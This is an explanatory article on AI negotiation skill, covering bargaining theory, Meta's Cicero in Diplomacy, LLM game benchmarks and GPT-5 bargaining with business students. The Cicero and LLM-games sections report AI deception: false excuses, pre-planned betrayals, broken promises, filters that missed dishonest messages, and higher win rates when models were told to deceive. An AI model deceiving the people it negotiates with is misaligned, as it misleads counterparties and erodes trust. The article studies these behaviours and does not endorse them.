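# How well AI systems negotiate against people, and what a privately held one would be worth in a deal

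## What bargaining skill can change in a deal

In a negotiation, two or more parties look for terms that each prefers to no deal. AI companies often negotiate with investors over share prices, with business partners over computing and licences, and with governments over rules and contracts. Their executives also negotiate with their boards. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take part. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students in exercises from business-school courses.

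An AI company also has models that it has not released. Suppose an insider, perhaps the chief executive, uses one of them to prepare for a deal or to conduct it, and nobody on the other side has anything as good. How much more the insider could win depends first on how much bargaining skill can change a deal's outcome.

### The surplus and who gets it

Suppose a founder owns a software company that is worth $100m to her if she keeps it. A larger firm wants the product, and building its own version would cost $140m. Keeping the company is the founder's walk-away option, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and building the product is the buyer's. Each option sets a reservation value, the worst terms that party would accept. The founder will not sell below $100m, and the buyer will not pay above $140m. The prices in between make up the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's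 limit were $90m, the zone would be empty, and even the best negotiator should walk away.

Any price in the zone leaves the two parties together $40m better off than no deal would. The price determines only how they split this surplus. At $120m each side gets half, and at $130m the founder gets three quarters. Pushing the price up to get a larger share is called value claiming.

Value creation means enlarging the surplus itself, and it usually takes more than one issue. Suppose the founder needs cash, so closing a month early is worth $6m to her but would cost the buyer $2m. Agreeing to the early date raises the surplus by $4m, to $44m. If they split that evenly, each side gains $22m, at a price of $116m. The founder accepts a lower price but gains $2m more than she would from an even split without the early close.

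### Where the price lands

The standard economic answer goes back to John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers settle on the terms that maximise the product of their two gains. A later version lets the gains count unequally, with a weight a for party 1 and 1 − a for party 2. If party 1 gains x out of a surplus P, and the parties can shift money freely between them, the product is x^a × (P − x)^(1 − a). It peaks at x = aP, so:

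party 1's payoff = party 1's walk-away value + a × P

In the founder's sale, the surplus to be divided (P) is $40m. If she and the buyer have equal bargaining weights, the price is $120m. If her weight is 0.6, the price rises to $124m, an increase of about 3 percent, and her share of the surplus grows by a fifth, from $20m to $24m.

If the weights are equal again but she has a rival bid of $120m, her floor rises to $120m, which leaves only $20m to divide, and the price is $130m. Without any extra bargaining skill, she gains $10m from the rival bid, two and a half times what she gained from the better weight.

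The $130m price depends on why the parties settle. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish an alternative that a party falls back on when an outside event ends the talks from one that it can take whenever it likes. If the parties settle because they fear a breakdown, the rival bid becomes the starting point for the split and $130m is right. If they settle because delay is costly, the rival bid matters only when it beats what the founder would have got by continuing to bargain. She would have got $120m anyway, so threatening to leave for $120m would not change the price, and a rival bid of $125m would raise it only to $125m. Real talks involve both pressures, so the $120m bid is worth somewhere between nothing and $10m to her.

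Delay has its own model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of size 1, and each refusal costs them a round. A dollar one round from now is worth d1 dollars today to party 1 and d2 to party 2, so a higher d means more patience. Whoever proposes offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be what party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y what party 2 keeps when it proposes. Then x = 1 − d2 × y and y = 1 − d1 × x, and substituting the second equation into the first gives:

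x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that this is the only possible division if neither side can rely on threats it would not carry out. If both parties have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the surplus. The excess over one half comes from going first, and it shrinks as both become more patient. If only the first proposer's patience increases to 0.95, its share rises to 0.690. The founder, who makes the first offer, would then get $127.6m instead of $121.1m. Being slightly more patient than the buyer gains her more than moving from a weight of 0.5 to 0.6.

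Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. If the parties differ in patience, their discount rates determine the weights. Party 1's weight is r2 / (r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which each side marks down future money. A founder who discounts at 10 percent a year, facing a buyer who discounts at 15 percent, has a weight of 0.6. That weight gets her the $124m even if she is no better at bargaining than the buyer.

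### Leverage is not skill

A high bargaining weight doesn't prove bargaining skill, because it may reflect leverage. Leverage is the strength a party gets from its position, meaning its alternatives, its patience and what it knows. Bargaining skill is the ability to get better terms from a given position. An AI company with three investors competing to get in has leverage whether or not it has a model that negotiates well, so an estimate of the model's worth has to exclude that leverage.

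Classical bargaining theory is of limited help in explaining the effect of skill because it deliberately leaves out differences in skill. Nash assumed that the parties were "equal in bargaining skill", and the theory's formulas give what each party would earn from its position alone if both bargained faultlessly. Binmore and colleagues note that economists before Nash had attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and they leave the question of how to improve that ability to psychology.

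*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews the laboratory evidence on alternating offers. The offers people make and reject suggest that they care about fairness as well as money. Better outside options move their demands in the direction the theory predicts, but not to the predicted level, and in a 2024 comparison changes in the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. The jump from 0.526 to 0.690 is therefore better evidence of direction than of size. The gap between theory and behaviour leaves room for a skilled party to gain, though people's preference for even splits also makes that harder.

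*Auctions vs. Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1994) compares how much money skill and leverage are worth to a seller, under conditions that heavily favor skill. One seller negotiates with a fixed number of bidders and can commit to any selling procedure, including final offers and a credible refusal to sell. Another seller has no negotiating power and must take the highest bid in an open auction, but has one more bidder. On average, the second seller earns more.

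Their simplest example fits the founder's sale. Suppose she knows only that a buyer's limit is between $100m and $140m, with every value equally likely. With one buyer, her best final offer is $120m, which half of all buyers would accept, so she gains $10m on average. An auction between two such buyers ends when the one with the lower limit drops out, at $113.3m on average, so she gains $13.3m. In another of their examples, the company is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only part of the information. Adding an ideal final offer to a two-bidder auction then raises revenue by 6.25 percent, while adding a third bidder raises it by 20 percent.

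The theorem holds however intelligent the negotiator is, so within its assumptions even the most advanced AI model could not gain the seller more than the extra bidder would. But the assumptions are strong: the bidders are alike and neutral toward risk, their private information is independent, they reveal only what it suits them to reveal, and price is the only issue. *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996), the published version, extends the result to bidders with related information, but restricts how the seller may negotiate. The seller must also be able to find another bidder, which an executive bargaining with their own board cannot do.

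### Five ways for skill to pay

A negotiator could gain the most by breaking one of those assumptions and working out the other side's limit from what it says and does. If the founder in the example above knew each buyer's limit exactly and could hold out for it, she would gain $20m on average, which is twice what the best uninformed offer earns and 50% more than the auction. But that gain depends on her being able to hold out. Binmore and colleagues, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that people can truly commit to a final offer, because the other side can dismiss the threat to walk away unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. Without commitment, knowing that a buyer's limit is $140m mostly keeps the founder from settling too low.

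A skilled bargainer can also change what the other side believes. A first offer can act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments toward it. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, describe how a high opening demand can change a buyer's idea of which prices are possible, and how an extreme one can discredit the seller or drive the buyer away. The founder's rival bid also raises the price because the buyer believes in it, so an invented bid would have the same effect until someone asked to see it.

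Third, a skilled negotiator can find trades across issues. The early closing date in the founder's sale was easy to spot because the example gives both sides' costs, but in a contract with thirty clauses, each party knows only its own. People seem to miss a fair amount of the possible gain. In a job-offer exercise with several issues, Zhu and colleagues found that 23 pairs of business students reached an average of 87 percent of the surplus available to them. If a negotiator recovers the missing 13 percent, half of it goes to the counterparty at equal weights, which may be why the counterparty agrees to look for it.

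Negotiators also make plain errors, such as accepting less than the walk-away option is worth, misreading a clause, or letting talks fail when a deal was possible. If one in ten sales like the founder's collapsed for no good reason, she would lose $2m on average at equal weights. Avoiding these collapses is worth half as much to her as raising her weight to 0.6, and it depends more on care than on brilliance.

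The fifth way skill can change a deal is through preparation that increases leverage. Before talks begin, a capable adviser can look for a second buyer, arrange finance so that delay hurts less, or find a way to do without the deal. Because one more bidder is worth so much, this may be the best use of a strong model in a sale, even if the model drafts none of the negotiation. Planning appears to help human negotiators too. In *From Preparation to Performance*, Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein used a complicated simulation that required real planning, and found that conscientious people planned more and claimed more value. Earlier studies had mostly given negotiators simple problems that needed little preparation.

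### How much people differ

For a long time researchers doubted that some people were reliably better negotiators than others. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, traced that consensus to an early review of limited data and tested it by pooling later studies. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted negotiation results, more strongly in field data than in the laboratory.

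The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes an experiment by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues in which nearly 150 MBA students split into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, in a different simulation each time. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 percent of the variation in scores.

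That is a large share of the variation, but its value in money depends on how much prices vary. Suppose that prices in sales like the founder's varied from one buyer-seller pair to another with a standard deviation of $4m, and that stable differences in sellers' skill produced 46 percent of the variance. A seller one standard deviation more skilled than average would then earn about $2.7m more. If prices hardly varied, the same advantage in skill would add very little. The 46 percent also doesn't limit what an AI could gain, because it describes differences among MBA students, and a model's skill could fall well outside their range.

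In a later experiment, however, reported in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) found that the particular pairing of negotiators explained more of the economic outcome in purely competitive bargaining than their individual traits did. The effect of a pairing is hard to measure because nobody can negotiate the same deal twice afresh, so they used twins as stand-ins: while one twin bargained with a counterpart, the other bargained elsewhere with the counterpart's twin. An edge measured against one set of opponents may therefore shrink or grow against another, so an edge measured on students may change in a boardroom.

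Intelligence is the quality in which a new model would most obviously excel, but the evidence that it helps negotiators is mixed. Barry and Friedman found that cognitive ability made no difference when management students haggled over a fixed sum, but was associated with markedly higher joint gains when the deal allowed for trades. In the experiment with the MBA groups, the most intelligent students created more value and claimed slightly less of it for themselves, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of simulated job negotiations, found no link between general mental ability and results. People who were better at recognising emotions raised the joint gains, and their counterparts also did better.

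If AI followed the human pattern, a smarter model would improve the joint result more than its owner's share of it. But AI may not follow that pattern. Smart people may claim less because they are content with a good joint result or care about how the other person feels, whereas an insider can instruct a model to press for every dollar.

Some of what looks like skill is also easy to acquire. In one experiment in *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power*, 63 pairs bargained for points, with one side in a stronger position. When the weaker side had no special preparation, the stronger side finished about 8 points ahead. When the weaker side had set a goal, or had a plan for pursuing one, the stronger side's advantage disappeared. Each condition had only about twenty pairs, so this is weak evidence for any claim about billion-dollar deals. Still,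 an ordinary model, including one the counterparty can buy, can supply a goal and a plan.

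## What Cicero's results in the game of Diplomacy show about negotiating

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, entered an AI system called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy, where it scored about twice as well as the people it played. It was the first AI to reach human level in the full game, which people play largely by making deals. Researchers have since disagreed about whether Cicero's deal-making explains its success. The answer affects how much of that success an insider could hope to repeat in a negotiation over money.

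### The game

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. The more centres a player holds, the more armies and fleets they can keep, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

Each turn starts with a negotiation period, when players send each other private messages in pairs. Then everyone submits orders at the same time. An attack on a unit of equal strength fails, so a player usually needs someone else's unit to support the attack. Players therefore talk mostly about who will support whom. The rules don't require anyone to keep a promise, and a player finds out that an ally has changed sides only when the orders appear.

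Outright wins are rare. In Cicero's league, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader gets 42 percent and the runner-up 27 percent. The shares add to 100 percent, so the average player gets 14.3 percent.

### How Cicero chose what to say

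Cicero combined a language model that wrote messages with a planning program that set their goals (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

Cicero's developers began with records of 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of those games included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in total. A language model trained only to imitate these messages would negotiate about as well as the people who wrote them. To do better, the developers labelled each message with an intent, meaning the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The language model learned to write messages that fit a given intent. During play, Cicero's planning system supplied the intent.

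To plan, Cicero had to predict what the other six players would do. Copying human records was too brittle, and pure calculation had failed in a different way. An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly at a table with several people, because it had never learned how people expect an ally to behave. The team's algorithm, piKL, is a compromise. It assumes that each player maximises:

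expected value of a strategy − λ × its distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the other players' moves are held fixed, the solution is that a player chooses each move with a probability proportional to:

(how often people choose it) × exp(its value / λ)

Suppose people in some position choose a safe move 80 percent of the time and a bold move, worth one point more, 20 percent of the time. piKL predicts the bold move 40 percent of the time when λ is 1, 65 percent when λ is 0.5, and close to the human rate of 20 percent when λ is very large.

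Conversation affects the first factor, because what people usually do next depends on what the players have just told each other. The second factor keeps Cicero from simply trusting promises that the sender would gain by breaking. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to stop fighting England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls its own fleet back. If England responds with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance of an attack and keeps fighting.

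Using those predictions, Cicero picked its own move almost entirely for its value, with λ at only 0.003. It then chose a move to suggest to its partner by listing the moves the partner was reasonably likely to make and picking the one that was best for Cicero (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement). A human negotiator does something similar by guessing the other side's reservation value and asking for terms just inside it.

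The language model then drafted messages, which went through a series of filters. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and rejected 53 percent of drafts in the tournament games. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how each draft would change the other players' moves and dropped any that would leave Cicero worse off. Cicero planned again every time it sent or received a message.

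### Forty games against people

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation and about two hours for each game. It sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8 percent on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent.

Cicero scored about 80 percent better than the 14.3 percent an average player would get, a large margin over 40 games. Its score was more than double its opponents' average, but that comparison slightly overstates the result because the shares in each game add up to 100, so every point Cicero gained came off its opponents' scores. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

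The opponents did not know that they were playing a machine. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero only when the study was over. Brown and colleagues kept it secret because several players in their earlier experiments, with a version of Diplomacy without messages, had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. During the 40 games, nobody wrote a message suggesting that they suspected a machine. One player said in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Bakhtin and colleagues think that the time pressure helped Cicero go unnoticed, and that people make mistakes similar to Cicero's.

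### Tactics or persuasion

Cicero may have won at Diplomacy without being the most skillful negotiator, although the game's maker, Avalon Hill, said that "the most skillful negotiator will climb to victory" (quoted in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024). In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, gave them ten minutes a turn, and told them that a machine was playing.

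Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had played only as well as the people. The supply centre counts are stronger evidence of its advantage. Copies of Cicero playing Austria finished with 7.9 centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria. Cicero also averaged more centres than people did with every other power, though with Italy the gap was only 4.1 to 3.9.

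To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter their planned moves before any talking began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that had not been in the plan. They also used a program that extracts promised moves from messages to count broken promises.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
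|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were therefore about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's mind. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from a lack of skill, because the players knew about the machine and became fairly good at spotting it. By their own account, they also lied to it more often, in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero compared with 2 percent of their messages to each other. Some of them may have ignored good suggestions because they came from Cicero. Nobody measured persuasion in the original league, where Cicero passed for human.

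In a second experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages. Depending on the game, those three used ordinary language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. They did best with messages about moves, but gained only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres. These results suggest that the messages did little to help Cicero win these games, but the experiment can't show how much they gained from a human ally, because copies of Cicero were much harder to persuade than people.

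There is stronger evidence that Cicero won through tactics. Before Cicero, Meta had built Diplodocus, which already played the version of the game without messages at expert level. Cicero also had limits as a negotiator, so it probably did not win by persuasion. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect a relationship over the course of a game. It also had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain itself.

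Still, "tactics" covers a good deal of what a negotiator is paid for. Cicero's planner worked out what to ask for, which requests the other side might accept, and which offers to distrust. A person could use that analysis and do the talking themselves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries something close to this, using the part of Cicero that estimates the value of a position to warn human players when a proposal is "too good to be true".

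### Whether Cicero was honest

Meta presented Cicero as a success for honest play. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page has a video titled "Using honesty as a tactic". To make Cicero honest, the team left out the 5 percent of turns in which players were most likely to have lied when they trained the model that labelled intents. In play, they tied each message to the move Cicero planned at that moment.

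Park, Goldstein and colleagues reviewed Cicero's game transcripts in *AI Deception* (2023) and called it "an expert liar". In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to protect England if anyone entered the North Sea, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero hadn't just changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England. Cicero also broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

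*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a third account, from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. He said that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves, since a player who lies often loses the trust of others. When it had settled on a move that an ally would hate, it stopped writing to that ally. An honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filters rejected every draft. On the next turn Cicero often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it.

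That apology was false, like the remark about the girlfriend. Meta's safeguards checked whether messages matched Cicero's planned moves, and neither statement was about a planned move. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan was also imperfect, catching 65 percent of such messages in a test by Bakhtin and colleagues.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, which can include a well-timed silence. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also judges Cicero by its effect on the other players, and classifies it as deceptive even though its designers aimed for honesty. The evidence on how often Cicero broke its word favours Meta. Cicero broke commitments to people at half the rate that people broke commitments to each other, although the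 count is rough because only about half of the cases flagged by the detection program were genuine, and the program missed nearly three in ten genuine cases. Park and colleagues' examples prove that Cicero deceived people, but they were not a random sample, so they don't show how often it did.

People trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, despite its better record. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, they marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of the messages they received from other people.

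### Language models in the same game

Meta built Cicero for one game, but ordinary chat models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in words and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model that anyone can download. The score adds up the years survived, the centres held at the end and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K2 with 40.6, while Google's much smaller Gemma 3 scored 29.4. Models that users rate highly in general chat tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.65. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were still invalid. No people took part, so the scores don't show how the models compare with human players.

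Exchanging messages did not clearly help the strongest models. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it slow to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar drop for o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which finished with fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed. Most of the models in that study proposed deals that benefited both sides, but they lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

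Instructions strongly affected how well a model played. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten with a plain prompt and nine out of ten with one that demanded constant attack. Models also played differently from one another without such instructions. In games between AI models released by Every, an online publication, o3 schemed against the others, while Anthropic's Claude often settled for peace when it could have tried to win. The four models that Duffy and colleagues checked broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises on average, though some of these may have been mistakes, since many orders were invalid.

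*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. Li and colleagues used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing specific moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gains in supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in gains. Li and colleagues then had three small models write replies in 1,000 situations from real games. The models offered less reassurance than people did and expressed fewer personal thoughts. Further training on messages from successful human turns made the models' style more like people's, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it made the models win more.

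The most useful recent comparison with people comes from a different game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified relative of the board game Risk, in which four players have secret objectives and can make private, non-binding deals. They made the planning easier so that negotiation would count for more. Forty students and faculty members played a total of 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5 percent of them. When AI models took the people's place in the same starting positions, a mixed group of six models won 22.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

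In games among AI models only, cutting a player off from negotiation reduced its win rate from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. The models bargained less hard than the people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 79.8 percent of its deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3 percent for people, and it promised military support about eight times as often as people did. It kept 77.7 percent of its agreements, while people kept 65.4 percent.

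Instructing the models to bargain harder raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and instructing them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. So their softness is at least partly a default that a user can change with a few sentences. The counterparty could do this with a public model as easily as an insider could with a private one.

### From a game score to a deal

Diplomacy is zero-sum, so two allies can gain together only if another player loses. Cicero's 25.8 percent is therefore not a share of a surplus, and it can't measure value creation. It is also a poor measure of value claiming in a two-party deal, because a Diplomacy player gains largely by choosing the right ally against a third player. The founder selling her software company faces one buyer and has no third party to ally against. Diplomacy is a closer parallel when several parties can combine, as when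 a chief executive needs a majority of the board.

Diplomacy's fixed rules also helped Cicero. Everyone can see the whole board, and a program can play the game against itself until it has a good estimate of what each position is worth. A company negotiating a computing contract has no such simulator, and its supplier will try to hide what each outcome is worth to it, which Cicero could calculate for its opponents. General-purpose models can read the contract and reason about it, but their Diplomacy results are weaker evidence than Cicero's of how well they negotiate with people, because most of their opponents were other models.

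Business deals also differ from Diplomacy because they involve contracts and lawyers. A Diplomacy player can promise support and withhold it a few minutes later, with no penalty except lost trust. In business, a signed contract makes many promises enforceable, so betrayal is much less profitable and it is safer to deal with someone you don't fully trust. Going silent before an attack worked well for Cicero, but a company that hides an important fact from an investor may end up in court. Lawyers also take days or weeks over a draft, while Cicero's opponents had five minutes to manage up to six conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues expected longer negotiations to be harder for an AI.

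Finally, players in the league could not see each other's usernames, so an ally whom Cicero betrayed in one game could not recognise it in the next. Even within a game, according to Zijlstra, the excuse about the unseen message worked only if Cicero did not repeat it to the same player. AI companies deal with the same few investors, suppliers and officials for years. Opponents who meet a system repeatedly can also learn from it. Zijlstra copied some of Diplodocus's methods and for a long time kept pace with it in a tournament.

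*TradeWar* (2026), a newer game in which language models negotiate over trade, describes its scope as "non-predictive", which warns against reading too much into its results. The same warning applies to Diplomacy. Tests in which the sides negotiate a price and either can walk away are a better guide to what a model could earn in a deal.

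## Testing language models against human negotiators

Only a few experiments have had language models bargain with people over money, and the results depend as much on the design of the experiment as on the model.

### What a sound test needs

Each side should have a payoff and a walk-away value that the other side can't see. Researchers need those numbers to calculate the surplus and how the parties split it. The people should have a reason to care about the terms, ideally pay that rises with their own gain. They should also be good negotiators, since a model that beats unmotivated volunteers may still lose to an investment banker.

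Researchers also need to balance who plays each role and who speaks first. In one exercise by Zhu and colleagues, AI models haggled with each other over the price of a contractor's job. The fitted estimates imply that a player in one of the two roles would get about 62 percent of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent, and that speaking first lowers a side's share by about 4 percentage points. A model that always played the better role would therefore look more skilled than it is.

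A negotiator's average gain has to include failed deals. Suppose the founder from the earlier example always demands $138m for her company, and half of her buyers walk away. She gains $38m in each completed sale but only $19m on average, less than the $20m she would make by always settling at $120m. Averaging only the completed sales would make the worse strategy look almost twice as good.

Finally, researchers should record whether people knew that they faced an AI, because people may bargain differently with a machine.

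The early tests fell well short of this standard. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, in which small neural networks and people divided books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. A version trained to raise its own score drove harder bargains but reached fewer agreements with people. It also learned to feign interest in an item so that it could later concede it. In *NegotiationArena* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), general-purpose language models bargained with each other and often behaved irrationally. For example, a model could raise its payoff by about 20 percent by pretending to be desperate, although desperation should weaken a bargainer's position.

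### GPT-5 against business students

The best direct evidence comes from *PieArena*, in which Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of negotiation courses at an American business school. The students knew they were dealing with an AI. Each side had private instructions and a private walk-away value, and the two exchanged written messages for up to six rounds.

In the first exercise, held in class during the final lecture, a student selling a small property to GPT-5 negotiated only the price. Any deal produced a surplus of $200,000. In the second, a take-home assignment, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated seven terms of a job offer, including salary, start date and location. Students played both roles and had just received coaching on how to trade concessions across issues.

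| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions that ended in a deal | 82 | 51 |
| Deals in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Students' average gain | $79,449 | 28,388 points |
| GPT-5's average gain | $120,551 | 22,682 points |
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| 95 percent interval for that share | 55.8–64.5% | 37.1–55.5% |

The main analyses use fewer deals because Zhu and colleagues drew random subsets in which students and GPT-5 spoke first equally often. The job-offer subset also balances the two roles.

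In half of the property deals analysed, GPT-5 worked with scaffolding, software that made it summarise the offers so far, infer the other side's priorities and plan its next message. It took 62.4 percent of the surplus with scaffolding and 58.1 percent without it. Both shares are significantly above half, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In the founder's sale, a share of 60.3 percent would mean a price of about $124m instead of $120m.

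These averages leave out the failed deals. If the seven failures count as zero and the analysed deals are typical of all the completed ones, GPT-5 gained about $111,000 per property session. A buyer who closed every deal at an even split would have gained $100,000, so counting the failures cuts GPT-5's edge over that buyer from about $21,000 to $11,000. A trained human buyer would presumably have failed to close some deals too, but the number is unknown because no two students bargained with each other over this property.

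The same gap makes it hard to rule out an advantage for the buyer. Students were always the sellers, and if the roles were as uneven as in the contractor exercise, being the buyer could alone explain the whole result. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reuses data from a similar exercise, a 2023 experiment in which people bargained with each other over a house. The median price was exactly midway between the two sides' limits. This is some evidence against a buyer's advantage, since it shows that selling a property isn't always a handicap, but the two exercises gave people different information.

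The students' incentives were also imperfect. They received course credit for taking part, individual feedback and an assignment to analyse their own performance. The only money was a $200 lottery prize for completed deals. A student who conceded another $30,000 lost no cash and became more likely to qualify for the lottery. Zhu and colleagues reply that a 1999 review of 74 experiments found no substantial effect of financial incentives on average behaviour in bargaining. The review eases concern about the students' effort, but the lottery may still have made them a little too willing to reach a deal.

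### Why the students did better over the job offer

With the job offer, the students got 53.8 percent of the surplus on average, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's share (p = 0.27). The experiment had an 85 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so a large gap in either direction is unlikely. A small gap is quite possible because the interval for GPT-5's share runs from a clear loss to a modest win.

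GPT-5's share was 14 percentage points lower in the job offer than in the property sale, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. One plausible reason is that the two exercises reward different skills. When only the price is open, a negotiator gains by opening aggressively and conceding slowly, which a model can do without embarrassment or fatigue. A job offer has seven terms, so a student who finds a good trade between them can gain without being more stubborn than the other side. With scaffolding, GPT-5 still ranked first among the 13 models that played the job-offer exercise against each other.

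The coaching may matter more. The students had just learned how to handle this type of negotiation, and working at home may have given them more time to think. The roles were also balanced this time. Because these conditions all changed together, the experiment can't show which one helped the students. If it was the coaching, a counterparty can get the same help from a course or a consultant. AI companies' deals with investors and suppliers usually have many terms, so the job offer is the closer parallel.

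It is also uncertain how well the students represent professionals. Zhu and colleagues rely on a 2011 comparison by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, who found that professionals did not significantly outperform students with some negotiation training. That supports using students to measure general bargaining technique, but a banker who has sold forty software companies also knows what buyers usually concede and can call one of them during the talks. Neither advantage could help in an exercise with invented facts and six rounds of messages. The study may also understate what current models can do, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and OpenAI has released newer models since.

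### People and models in separate games

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used better incentives in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They recruited 216 people online, put them in groups of three and paid them whatever they gained by trading. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, moving it from the first to the second created a surplus of 70 cents. The players rotated as proposer over nine turns, and the other two could accept or reject each proposed trade.

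Qian and colleagues then replayed the same 144 games with the same starting positions, using two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a program written for the game. The program is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have. It picks the offer with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = own gain if someone accepts × probability that someone accepts

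An offer that has a 30 percent chance of acceptance and would earn $2.00 is worth 60 cents on average, so it beats one that has a 90 percent chance and would earn 50 cents, which is worth 45 cents. After each response, the agent rules out the values that don't fit that response.

The Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o performed similarly, capturing 54 to 69 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 percent. More elaborate prompts did not help the language models much.

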